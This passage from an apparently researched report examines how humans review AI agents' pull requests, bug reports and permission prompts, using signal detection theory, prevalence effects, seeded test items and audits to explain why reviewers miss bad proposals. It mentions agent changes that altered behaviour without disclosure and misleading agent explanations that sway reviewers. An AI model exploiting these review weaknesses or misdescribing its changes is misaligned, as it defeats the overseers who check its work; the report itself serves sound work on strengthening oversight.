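Only 35.7% of the rejections showed a clear failure by the agent, such as a failing test or a comment that the change did not work. Another 31.2% had workflow causes, such as duplication or long inactivity. The researchers found no visible reason for the remaining 33.1%. The 37% rejection rate therefore does not measure how much of the agents' work was faulty. Rejections without a clear agent failure were not necessarily mistakes either, since a maintainer may read a request carefully and reject it without giving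 a reason, and a duplicate may contain working code that nobody needs. If "good" means only that the code works, anywhere from 0% to 64% of the sampled rejections could be false rejections.

*Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) found no clear reason for 67.9% of 654 rejections. This is a higher share than Peralta and colleagues found, probably because they had removed requests without any human comment. Human contributors' rejected requests went unexplained almost as often as agents' (62.4% against 69.0%), so the lack of explanation is not mainly a reaction to AI. Some rejections may not involve a reviewer's judgement, since inactivity accounted for 32% of Devin's, and Devin can close its own requests after a week without activity.

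Of the merged requests that Peralta and colleagues inspected, 79.1% showed no feedback loop, meaning that the agent had not revised the code in response to a comment and no reviewer had corrected it. This is not enough to establish rubber-stamping, because a maintainer who reads a sound change closely and finds nothing to fix leaves the same record as one who does not read it.

In some of these cases, the reviewer had asked for the change. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,262 agent changes intended to make software faster. The person running Codex, Cursor or Claude Code usually opens the request under their own account, and that same person made 81% to 95% of the merges, depending on the agent. They may have tested the change first or simply trusted it. The owner of wavesurfer.js, an audio library, merged a 19-line change by Codex after four minutes without commenting.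 The change was meant to store a result for reuse but never stored it, so the program kept recalculating it.

Qi and colleagues' main finding, published in September 2026, was that projects that had merged a larger share of past agent requests were more likely to merge new ones. Projects that had merged at most 40% of earlier requests merged 33% of the new ones, compared with 57% for projects in the middle and 84% for those that had merged more than about 90%. The type of inefficiency, the presence of tests and any attached measurements did not reliably distinguish merged changes from rejected ones.

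A high past merge rate could come from lenient maintainers, or from projects that give agents easier tasks or clearer instructions, so that more of the proposals are good. In the equation, a higher F and a higher p can have the same effect. In one case from the crewAI project, though, two proposals had the same content. Devin proposed deleting two lines that duplicated text in a prompt, nobody approved the request, and Devin closed it after eight days. Four weeks later a human developer proposed the same deletion. Another contributor approved it within seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes after that.

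The code still seems to affect whether maintainers merge a change. Qi and colleagues showed a language model 40 pairs of changes and asked which change in each pair it would merge. Each pair had one merged and one rejected change by the same agent in the same project, with the outcomes removed. In 33 pairs, the model chose the change that maintainers had merged, often because the other added new mechanisms instead of replacing existing code. The changes were public, so some may have been in the model's training data, but the result suggests that the maintainers' decisions were not arbitrary.

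Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, used information available when someone opens a request, such as the length of its description and the number of files it changes, to predict whether maintainers would merge it. Their best models scored above 0.95 on F1, which combines precision and recall, but if maintainers merge four requests in five, a program that always predicts a merge already scores 0.89. The models' accuracy also doesn't show whether clear descriptions accompany good code or whether maintainers judge the code by its description.

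The lowest approval rate comes from pull requests that maintainers had already marked as AI slop. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests with such labels or titles and found 1,786, opened between July 2024 and July 2026. Maintainers had merged 0.6% of them. Those closed without being merged were open for a median of about six hours.

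The low merge rate is not evidence that maintainers recognise slop accurately. The researchers found the requests through the maintainers' own labels, so a low rate was almost inevitable. Maintainers gave no reason for 439 of the requests, and for another 117 the only reason was that the request looked AI-generated. Only 4.1% of the submitters protested, but someone who sends dozens of generated requests may not care about any one of them. Two projects supplied about 42% of the sample.

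### Whether reviewers have become more lenient

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten requests from AI agents in AIDev. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while the number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. Over the same months, approval of requests from humans in the same projects declined, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, a weakening response to something seen repeatedly.

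Better proposals could produce much of the same pattern. A reviewer who always approved 60% of good proposals and 10% of bad ones would show the whole rise in approvals if the share of good proposals went from 36% to 65%. Reviewers can also be expected to comment less when there is less to criticise. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality and say they cannot rule out improvement in the agents. They found that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did, which counts against a general improvement. But experienced reviewers may also have learned which tasks to give an agent and how to describe them, so that the proposals they saw improved as they gained experience.

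*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) reports the same relationship between experience and approval, but it also uses AIDev, so it adds little independent support. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that merge rates for agents' pull requests rose and fell over four quarters without a steady trend.

An analysis cited in *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found no record of human review for 61.4% of agent requests. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that the share of merged agent requests without human review fell from more than 50% in mid-2025 towards 14%, the usual level for human contributions, by early 2026. This is compatible with Yu and colleagues' findings, because more requests can receive a review while each review becomes less thorough. Agarwal and colleagues warn that some results depend on definitions.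 For example, agent requests get more or less independent review than human ones depending on whether the developer who started the agent counts as an independent reviewer.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that in leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026, code output grew while the number of human review comments per line fell. This too could reflect either less scrutiny or cleaner code.

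The studies measure approval in different ways, so their percentages are not comparable.

| Study | When the requests date from | Approval measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakashima and colleagues | January–August 2025 | merged, as a share of closed agent requests | 55–86%, depending on the agent |
| Peralta and colleagues | 2025 | merged, as a share of closed requests with a human comment | 63% |
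| Yu and colleagues | January–July 2025 | "approved", as a share of all reviews | 28%, rising to 42% |
| Qi and colleagues | up to October 2025 | merged, as a share of closed performance fixes | 57% |
| Raskin and colleagues | July 2024–July 2026 | merged, as a share of requests flagged as slop | 0.6% |

Apart from the slop requests, all the verdicts in the table concern agents from 2025. Agents have improved a lot since then, which has probably raised the base rate, so these percentages are not a suitable benchmark for a reviewer today.

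### Seeded items

An organisation can measure H and F directly with seeded items, test proposals with a known right answer that it places in the queue without notice. The share of good seeds that the reviewer approves estimates H, and the share of bad seeds estimates F. The approval rate on real proposals then becomes useful, because the equation can be solved for the base rate:

p = (approval rate − F) / (H − F).

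For the strong reviewer, this gives (0.135 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 0.10.

Airports have long tested baggage screeners this way. Threat image projection software adds the image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray picture of a passenger's bag. The screener has to report it, and the software then reveals that it was a test. The airport can use these tests to measure each screener's detection rate, which it couldn't do with real bombs because they are far too rare.

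Anthropic ran a similar test on permission prompts with 1,053 paid testers. Once per session, the researchers replaced a prompt's text with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused, a false approval rate of 86.4%. An approval rate could not have shown this, because if one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and users approve all the safe ones, catching 13.6% of the dangerous prompts instead of all of them raises the approval rate by less than 0.1 percentage points.

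The result is much stronger evidence of poor review than the 93% figure, but it may not match the rate in ordinary use. The testers had less to lose in an artificial environment than on their own computers, but they also knew that someone was evaluating them, and the command was an obvious one. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since it published the test to support replacing most prompts with an automatic classifier.

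The number of seeds limits what an organisation can learn about one reviewer. Suppose that six of the 60 proposals a reviewer checks each day are seeds, three good and three bad. After 20 working days, the reviewer has seen 60 of each. The strong reviewer would approve about 54 of the good seeds and the weak one about 27, a clear difference. Of the bad seeds, the strong reviewer would be expected to approve three and the weak one six, and chance could easily produce that gap. The test would also have used a tenth of the reviewer's time.

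Seeds also have to resemble real proposals, because reviewers may learn to recognise artificial ones. A team can plant only the kinds of error it has thought of. Planting many examples of a rare error makes it more common, which can change how often reviewers notice it. If a reviewer approves a bad seed, someone must withdraw it before it takes effect. On a volunteer project such as curl, fake reports would take hours from maintainers who are already overloaded.

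### Blind second review

A second person can also judge a sample of the same proposals. The original verdicts should be hidden, because a reviewer who knows a colleague's decision may go along with it. This method uses real proposals, so nobody has to invent errors.

The rate at which two reviewers disagree gives a minimum for their combined error rate. If every proposal has a right answer and the reviewers disagree on 12% of them, one of the two is wrong each time, so their error rates add up to at least 12%. Their combined error rate can be high even if they rarely disagree, because both may miss the same subtle bug or believe the same misleading explanation from the agent.

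Raw agreement can also be high by chance. Two people who each approve 13.5% of proposals at random will agree about 77% of the time, mostly on rejections. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is about zero for random reviewers and one for perfect agreement. Peralta and colleagues' readers scored about 0.90 when they classified reasons for rejection, which shows that they applied the categories consistently, but not that the maintainers' verdicts were right.

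When two reviewers disagree, someone still has to find out who is correct, which takes more time or better evidence than either reviewer had. Second review also doubles the review work on every proposal in the sample.

### Audits of approved and rejected proposals

Qi and colleagues audited past verdicts on the performance changes by running the old and new versions of the code. Of 23 rejected changes that had reported a measurement, the claimed improvement held in six, partly held in four and did not hold in 13. Of 30 merged changes, 18 delivered an improvement that met the researchers' standard, three fell short of the claim, and nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Fourteen of the merged changes also altered the program's behaviour in ways their descriptions did not mention. The researchers chose and tested the two groups differently, so the figures can't show how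 well maintainers tell good changes from bad, but they do show that some rejected claims were true and that some merged changes did not do what they were supposed to.

Bodkin and colleagues propose auditing the people responsible for AI research work instead of the code. An independent auditor would choose a piece of work and ask those responsible for it to explain it without AI help. If they could not, development of that work would stop until they could. Such an audit could expose rubber-stamping, but someone can understand a change well and still be wrong to approve it.

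Rejected proposals need to be audited because mistakes among them rarely come to light otherwise. In the running example, both reviewers reject an average of 259.5 proposals a day. The strong reviewer's rejections include three good proposals (1.2%), and the weak reviewer's include 16.5 (6.4%). A random sample of 300 rejections from each would contain about three good proposals from the strong reviewer and 19 from the weak one. This sample and a similar one of approvals are enough to estimate all four cells of the two-by-two table, and from them p, H and F.

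If an audit of n randomly sampled verdicts finds no errors, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 3/n, with 95% confidence. If the true error rate is e, the chance of finding no errors in the sample is (1 − e)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when e is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With no errors in 300 re-checked verdicts, the upper limit is therefore about 1%. A single error would raise it to about 1.6%.

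The rule assumes that the auditor picks items at random and recognises every error. If the auditor notices only half the errors, a clean sample of 300 supports a limit of about 2%. The limit also applies only to the kind of verdict sampled. A 1% error rate among 259.5 rejections is 2.6 good proposals a day, or nearly 9% of the 30 available. A clean audit of 300 rejections is therefore compatible with a hit rate of 91%.

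At six minutes per item, checking 300 takes 30 hours, or five of the reviewer's working days. That may be worthwhile for bug reports. For an agent's commands, an error rate just under 1% could mean several harmful approvals in every thousand. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would require about 3,000 checks with no errors, or 300 hours.

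## How the share of good proposals shifts the reviewer's threshold

The calculations so far assume that a reviewer's hit rate and false approval rate are fixed. Both can change when the share of good proposals changes, even if the reviewer's skill does not. Someone who knows that nine in ten bug reports are wrong has reason to doubt the next one before opening it, and will want stronger evidence before approving it. Signal detection theory, a mathematical model of decisions under uncertainty, separates how much evidence a person demands from how well they can tell good from bad.

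### Evidence and the decision threshold

Engineers and psychologists developed signal detection theory in the 1950s, partly for radar operators who had to decide whether a faint blip was an aircraft or noise. We can apply it to review by assuming that reviewers combine everything they know about a proposal, such as the code and the test results, into a single score for how good it looks. Good proposals score higher on average, but the scores overlap because some bad proposals look convincing and some good ones look wrong.

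In the standard version of the model, the scores of bad proposals follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of good proposals follow a curve of the same shape with a mean of d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). This distance between the curves is the reviewer's discriminability. When d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the reviewer is guessing, and when d′ is 4, the curves hardly overlap.

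The reviewer approves every proposal that scores above the decision threshold, k. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, the hit rate and false approval rate are

H = Φ(d′ − k) and F = Φ(−k).

A reviewer who raises the threshold approves a smaller share of the bad proposals and also of the good ones. To approve more good proposals without approving more bad ones, the reviewer needs a higher d′, meaning a better ability to tell the two apart. More time, a better test or more knowledge of the program might raise it.

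An organisation that has measured H and F with seeded items can calculate d′ = z(H) − z(F) and k = −z(F), where z is the inverse of Φ. The strong reviewer in the earlier comparison, with a hit rate of 90% and a false approval rate of 5%, has a d′ of 2.9. The weak reviewer, with rates of 45% and 10%, has a d′ of 1.2. Telling the weak reviewer to be stricter or more lenient would reduce one kind of error and increase the other, but would not produce the strong reviewer's results.

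### Where the threshold should be

The best threshold depends on the costs of the two errors. Let A be the cost of a false approval and R the cost of a false rejection, and suppose that after examining a proposal the reviewer puts the probability that it is good at q. Approving has an expected cost of (1 − q)A and rejecting has an expected cost of qR. Approving is cheaper when

q > A / (A + R).

If a false rejection is as bad as a false approval, the reviewer should approve any proposal that is more likely to be good than bad. If a false rejection is nine times as bad, the reviewer should approve any proposal with more than a 10% chance of being good.

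The base rate, p, matters because it is the probability that a proposal is good before the reviewer looks at it. By Bayes' rule, the odds after looking are the odds before, p/(1 − p), multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a score is among good proposals than among bad ones. For the two bell curves, the likelihood ratio at score x is exp(d′x − d′²/2). Solving for the score at which approving and rejecting cost the same gives the best threshold:

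k* = d′/2 + (1/d′) · ln[((1 − p)/p) · (A/R)].

The point d′/2 lies midway between the two curves. The rest of the formula raises the threshold when bad proposals are common or false approvals do a lot of harm, and lowers it in the opposite cases. For a reviewer with a d′ of 2, the formula gives these results.

| Base rate | Cost of a false rejection, relative to a false approval | Best threshold | Hit rate | False approval rate |
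|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | equal | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | equal | 2.1 | 46% | 2% |
| 10% | 3 times | 1.5 | 67% | 6% |
| 10% | 9 times | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |

In the running example, an ideal reviewer who treats both errors as equally bad approves about 14 of the 30 good proposals and five bad ones a day, and rejects the other 16 good ones. Lowering the threshold to 1 would save 11 of those 16 but let through another 38 bad proposals. If both errors are equally bad, a reviewer who rejects more than half of the good proposals may therefore be doing as well as the evidence allows. A large number of false rejections is not enough to show that a reviewer is careless or prejudiced against AI.

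For bug reports, the two errors should not be weighted equally, because missing a security hole does more harm than wasting a developer's afternoon. If a false rejection does nine times as much harm as a false approval, the best threshold falls back to 1, and the reviewer approves 25 good reports a day along with 43 bad ones. Nearly two thirds of the reports developers receive would then describe no real bug, and developers might complain about the reviewer even though the threshold is right. If a manager only asks reviewers to "be careful", they have to guess which error to avoid.

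Discriminability (d′) changes the result even more. If both kinds of error are equally bad and 10% of proposals are good, an ideal reviewer with a d′ of 3 approves 23 of the day's 30 good proposals and about three bad ones. One with a d′ of 1 approves about one good proposal and one bad one a day, which is hardly better than rejecting everything unread. Nobody knows how much a reviewer's d′ falls when the time per proposal drops from six minutes to 72 seconds. If d′ fell from 2 to 1, reviewing this queue would achieve almost nothing.

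### When nearly every proposal is good

When most proposals are good, the ideal threshold shifts toward acceptance. The next table shows what an ideal reviewer with a d′ of 2 and equal costs would do with 1,000 proposals.

| Base rate | Bad proposals submitted | Bad proposals stopped | Bad proposals approved | Good proposals rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 421 | 79 | 79 |
| 90% | 100 | 46 | 54 | 16 |
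| 99% | 10 | 1 | 9 | fewer than 1 |

As the AI system improves, the reviewer approves fewer bad proposals but also rejects a smaller share of the bad ones submitted. When 99% of proposals are good, this reviewer approves 90% of the bad ones. In a log of verdicts, that would look like rubber-stamping, although the reviewer considers every proposal.

Treating both errors as equally bad makes even less sense for an agent's commands. If a false approval is 99 times as bad as a false rejection, the ideal reviewer stops eight of the ten dangerous commands but also refuses 157 harmless ones. Few users would tolerate that for long. If d′ rose to 4, the reviewer could stop nearly all ten while refusing only about 23 harmless commands. A clearer description of what a command will do could therefore help more than asking the reviewer to be more cautious.

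In Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands, testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands. If they approved 97% of harmless commands, roughly the rate at which ordinary users approve all commands, their d′ for permission prompts was about 0.8. This estimate is rough because the testers were not ordinary users. It does suggest that a lenient threshold was only part of the testers' difficulty, since stricter testers with the same d′ would have refused a great many harmless commands as well.

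### The prevalence effect

Most of the evidence on how people respond to rarity comes from visual search experiments, in which a person looks at a picture and reports whether it contains a target, such as a gun in a bag. None of these experiments used AI proposals. When most proposals are bad, the equivalent of the rare target is a good proposal, and missing it is a false rejection, whereas when most are good, it is a bad proposal, and missing it is a false approval.

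In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search for targets in images somewhat like those at an airport checkpoint. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, by Fleck and Mitroff, reports that the volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. This tendency to miss items more often when they are rare is called the prevalence effect. Later experiments found the same effect with guns and knives in simulated baggage X-rays. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, by Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), notes that in signal detection terms, the main change was a stricter threshold for reporting a target.

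Professionals show the effect too. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that Wolfe and other researchers found it in US airport screeners. The best test in a real workplace involved breast cancer screening. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) secretly added 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal work of 14 hospital radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of scans with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory session, where the share was 50%.

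The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. False alarms were less common in the clinic (20% against 27%), although chance could explain that difference.

The laboratory and the clinic differed in more than prevalence. The laboratory readers knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues think motivation would, if anything, have been higher in the clinic, which would make the extra misses there harder to explain without prevalence. They could not vary prevalence within one setting, because raising the share of cancers to 50% in a real clinic would have revealed the experiment, and reading thousands of normal scans in a laboratory would have taken too long.

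The frequency of each kind of target may matter as well as the overall rate. Stephen Mitroff, one of the researchers on the correctable-search experiment, later analysed data from a mobile game in which players search luggage for 78 illegal items. The detection rate was 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% for those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A user who reliably refuses requests to delete a folder might still approve a rarer kind of harmful command.

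### Mistaken judgements or hasty key presses

Fleck and Mitroff argued that many of these misses are slips of the hand. After pressing the "no target" key hundreds of times, a person may press it again just before realising a target was there. They asked 20 young adults to search for tools among pictures of toys, clothes, food and birds, and gave half of them a key to reverse their previous answer.

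| Share of images with a tool | Missed, no correction key | Missed, with correction key |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Participants used the key almost entirely to correct misses, and when they had it, the differences between the three miss rates were no longer statistically significant. Many participants had evidently seen the tool but answered too soon.

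Several later findings suggest that rushing the common answer is only part of the explanation. Miss rates stayed fairly high even when researchers penalised very fast answers, although Fleck and Mitroff replied that participants might have been watching the clock instead of the picture. A simulated baggage search that the security writer Bruce Schneier (2010) quotes in *The Limits of Visual Inspection* is harder to dismiss. When 98% of bags contained a target, people raised more false alarms, but they did not give the very frequent "target" answers any faster. Eye tracking also shows that people look at fewer objects in each picture when targets are rare, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, and they cannot correct a miss of an object they never looked at.

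Attention may also drift when targets are rare. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in either 10% or 50% of images. They attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering thoughts.

Participants in the tool search answered in under three seconds on average. Radiologists usually take 30 to 90 seconds over an X-ray, and Fleck and Mitroff acknowledged that they were unlikely to make many such slips, citing a laboratory study that found no effect of prevalence on radiologists' accuracy. The clinic experiment six years later, however, found more misses when disease was rare. Speed probably matters in AI review too. A programmer who spends 72 seconds or six minutes on a bug report has time to notice a slip, but someone clicking through permission prompts may not. An undo button would help that user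 only if the software waited a few seconds before running the command.

### Whether people shift too far

The error rates in these papers allow a rough comparison between the volunteers' threshold and the ideal one. In the tool search without a correction key, the false alarm rate was 0.70% when half the images contained a tool and 0.06% when 2% did. Together with the miss rates, these figures give a d′ of about 3.7 in both cases, so the volunteers' ability to tell the images apart had not changed. Their threshold for reporting a tool rose by about 0.8 when tools were rarer, while the ideal reviewer's would have risen by about 1.0 if the seriousness of each type of error had stayed the same.

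By this measure, the volunteers did not overreact when tools were rare, but they were too strict even when half the images contained one. Their threshold was then higher than it should have been if misses and false alarms were equally bad, even though the instructions had stressed that missing a tool was dangerous. The calculation pools ten people, counts hasty key presses as judgements and relies on only about six false alarms in the rare condition, so small differences mean little.

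The same calculation for the mammograms gives a larger gap. When the share of cancers falls from 50% to 1% and the consequences of each kind of error stay the same, an ideal reader should demand a likelihood ratio 99 times as high before reporting a cancer. The radiologists' rates imply that the ratio they demanded roughly doubled. The consequences did differ, because only the clinic's patients could come to harm, and that would justify a smaller shift. The d′ calculated from the pooled rates was also lower in the clinic (1.4 against 1.8), so a stricter threshold may not account for all the additional misses.

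These figures do not support the idea that people shift much further than an ideal reviewer would. The prevalence effect is harmful mainly where missing the rare item is much worse than a false alarm, because any rise in the threshold then leads to more misses. A security team that worries about missed vulnerabilities has to tell its reviewers how serious each kind of error is, because it cannot rely on their ordinary sense of what is likely.

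### When rare categories widen

Rarity can also have the opposite effect. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from purple to blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%. These students began to call dots blue that they had earlier classed as not blue. The effect persisted when the researchers told students that blue dots would become less common or asked them to stay consistent. Offering $10 to the five most consistent participants seems to have weakened the effect but did not remove it. When blue dots became more common, students counted fewer shades as blue.

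In another experiment, Levari and colleagues asked 84 students to act as an ethics board and approve or reject 240 short proposals for scientific studies. The researchers had sorted the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical, using scores from an earlier group of raters. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and describe it as a remedy for itching. For half the students, the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%. By the end, these students rejected ambiguous proposals more often than at the start, while students who saw a constant mix did not.

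The proposals were written by people and were at most 37 words long, so the experiment provides little evidence about how someone would review a thousand-line code change. It also had no objectively right answers, only the average opinion of the raters. A maintainer may reasonably hold a coding agent to a stricter standard this year than last, provided that the change in standard is deliberate. If the standard rises unnoticed, reviewers may start rejecting code changes over trivial matters of style because serious faults have become rare. The approval rate could then stay flat while the proposals improve, and managers would underestimate the improvement.

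### Why feedback matters

The two effects seem to contradict each other, since rare targets made people less willing to report them in the baggage searches and more willing in the dot experiments. Lyu and colleagues suspected that feedback made the difference. They ran an online version of the dot experiment in which the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10%. Participants became less willing to call a dot blue when they learned after every answer whether it was right, and more willing when they had no feedback. Discriminability hardly changed in either case.

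According to the researchers, people rely on whatever information they have. Without feedback, they notice that they keep answering "no", and may compensate by saying "yes" more often. With feedback, they see that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, so they say "yes" less often. A second experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes gave similar results, except that participants who did the part with feedback first did not shift their threshold in the part without it. They seem to have kept the standard they had just learned.

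In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (2026), Cox extended the idea to visual search, comparing targets that appeared in 80% and 20% of images. The 106 participants who received feedback missed more of the rarer targets. Another 98 who received no feedback showed no reliable change in misses and raised more false alarms.

Feedback does not fully explain the shift in threshold. Participants in the tool search received no feedback, yet they missed more tools when tools were rare. On-screen notices told them how common the tools would be, which may have had the same effect as feedback. But Levari and colleagues also warned some participants that blue dots would become rarer, and those participants still widened their category of blue.

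If the laboratory results carry over to AI review, the two kinds of stream should behave as follows.

| Stream | Rare kind | With feedback on every verdict | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly bad, such as speculative bug reports | good proposals | stricter, with more false rejections | more lenient, with more false approvals |
| Mostly good, such as permission requests | bad proposals | more lenient, with more false approvals | stricter, with more false rejections |

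Real reviewers usually get feedback on only one kind of error. Developers complain when a reviewer approves a report of a bug they cannot reproduce, but wrongly rejected reports rarely come to light. With permission requests, the user notices a needless refusal at once, while a harmful approval may go unnoticed for weeks. In both cases, the feedback would push the reviewer towards missing the rare kind of proposal, which is a valid bug report or a harmful permission request. This is an inference from the experiments, which gave feedback on every answer or on none.

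### Reversals after a streak

A reviewer's previous verdicts can also affect the next one. The gambler's fallacy is the belief that a random process is due to change after a run of identical results. People expect short random sequences to alternate more often than such sequences do. In Chen, Moskowitz and Shue's 2015 slides for *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, an imagined series of coin flips never has more than two identical results in a row, while a real series of the same length has runs of five heads and five tails.

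*Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) looked for this belief in the decisions of US asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires. It found that an approval made the next approval less likely, which should not happen if successive cases are unrelated. According to PBS's *How gamblers fallacy affects your decision making*, the tendency was slight, but stronger after longer streaks, among less experienced people, and when successive cases were similar or close together in time. It was also stronger where people had less incentive to be accurate.

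Chen and colleagues found that quotas, learning and a wish to treat all parties fairly fitted the evidence less well than the gambler's fallacy. They could not entirely rule out a contrast effect, in which an average case looks weak because the one before it was strong. The two explanations call for different remedies. Reminding a loan officer that streaks happen by chance might reduce the gambler's fallacy, but it would not reduce a contrast effect, because the officer would still see an application that follows a strong one as weaker than it is.

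When good proposals become rare, the threshold shifts for as long as the mix stays the same, whereas a streak shifts it for only one or two decisions. Streaks may therefore hardly change the average approval rate, but they make reviews less consistent, because the verdict on a borderline proposal depends on its place in the queue. In the bell-curve model, if the threshold varies between proposals with standard deviation s, for reasons unrelated to the proposals, the effective d′ falls to d′/√(1 + s²). If s is 0.5, a d′ of 2 falls to about 1.8.

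Long streaks are normal when a queue is mostly good or mostly bad. In the running example, the chance that the next ten proposals are all bad is about 35%. After rejecting ten in a row, the reviewer may feel that a good one is due and approve a doubtful eleventh. If one permission request in 100 is dangerous, the chance of seeing none in the next 100 is 37%, and a user who expects one by then may refuse something harmless. If a reviewer's threshold is already too strict, a streak of rejections could briefly offset part of the prevalence effect, but only by luck.

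Unlike coin flips, an agent's requests can be related to one another. An agent that has misunderstood its task may well follow one bad command with several more, so the user should become more suspicious after refusing one. Testing for streak effects in a log of verdicts therefore requires proposals in random order, since otherwise a real run of bad proposals would be mixed up with the reviewer's reaction to it.

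### Signal detection as an account of oversight

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to people who supervise AI. Langer and colleagues define the signal as an inaccurate or unfair output, so their "hit" is a correct rejection in the two-by-two table used here, and their "false alarm" is a false rejection. Effective oversight requires the person to detect errors reliably and then intervene effectively. They describe detection in terms of the overseer's sensitivity, which corresponds to d′, and response bias, which corresponds to the threshold.

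If an overseer lets errors through because they are hard to see, the organisation needs better information, tools or training. If the overseer sees the errors but hesitates to object, the overseer needs clearer instructions about the consequences of accepting or refusing, or the authority to refuse. Training in spotting errors will do little for an overseer who already sees them, and an order to refuse more often will mostly do harm if the overseer's d′ is low. An overseer may also accept an output because a machine produced it, which is a separate problem from how often the machine is wrong.

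Unfair outputs can be impossible to detect one at a time. A recruiter who sees one candidate's low score may have no way to know that the software scores women lower on average. The recruiter's d′ for that fault is then close to zero, whatever the threshold. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, therefore distinguish correcting individual outputs from overseeing aggregate data, in which somebody examines decisions over days or weeks. They also count the errors that people introduce by intervening. A reviewer who stops every bad proposal but rejects many good ones achieves error detection but not what they call synergy, where the person and the AI together do better than either alone.

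If the prevalence effect applies to AI outputs as it does to X-rays, reviewers will catch a smaller share of the remaining errors as systems become more accurate. The experiments described above can suggest this but not establish it, because they varied how often a picture contained a target or a dot was blue. An organisation can check by measuring its reviewers' hit rate and false approval rate before and after a large improvement in the model.

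### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to make rare items common for a while. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven methods that Wolfe and colleagues tried for helping people find rare targets. These included having two people search together, forcing people to answer more slowly, adding more frequent targets of other kinds and putting several targets in one picture. The only method that raised detection was inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback between longer periods of rare targets without feedback.

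The bursts also led to more false alarms. A lower threshold would both reduce misses and increase false alarms, so the improvement does not show that people became better at telling targets from non-targets. This trade-off may be worthwhile for a bug-report queue in which missed vulnerabilities are the main worry, but it would make matters worse for a team whose developers already receive too many false reports.

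Bursts also take up reviewing time. A burst of 20 practice proposals, half of them good, uses two of the reviewer's six hours if each proposal takes six minutes to check. Short practice proposals would take less time, but the reviewer might not apply what they learned from them to long proposals.

Adding a few known targets to the work has less support. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested inserted "catch trials", the screening equivalent of seeded items, and found that they did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan. Seeded items are still useful for measuring a reviewer, but a few may not be enough to change the reviewer's threshold.

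In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal than when they were equal. When frequency favoured one target and reward favoured another, frequency had the stronger influence. The experiment suggests that an organisation could reduce the prevalence effect, but not overcome it, by paying or praising reviewers more for rare catches than for ordinary ones. Unequal rewards can also encourage people to report targets that are not there, so the organisation would have to count false alarms as well as catches.

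## Why reviewers approve wrong AI proposals

In the visual search experiments, people looked at a picture and decided for themselves what was in it. Someone who reviews an AI system's proposal also sees the system's answer, and often a fluent explanation of why it is right. This information can change the reviewer's verdict even when the evidence on the screen shows that the proposal is bad. Some early experiments on this effect used simulated cockpits, and later ones tested doctors, recruiters and people who check data.

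### Following wrong advice and missing what the machine missed

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error, either of which can result in a false approval. In a commission error, a person follows a machine's advice without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. In an omission error, a person fails to notice a problem because the machine did not report it. Suppose a coding agent submits its payroll fix with a summary of the risks. A reviewer who believes the summary and approves the change despite a failed test on the same page makes a commission error. A reviewer who misses a security hole because the summary doesn't mention it, and so approves the change, makes an omission error.

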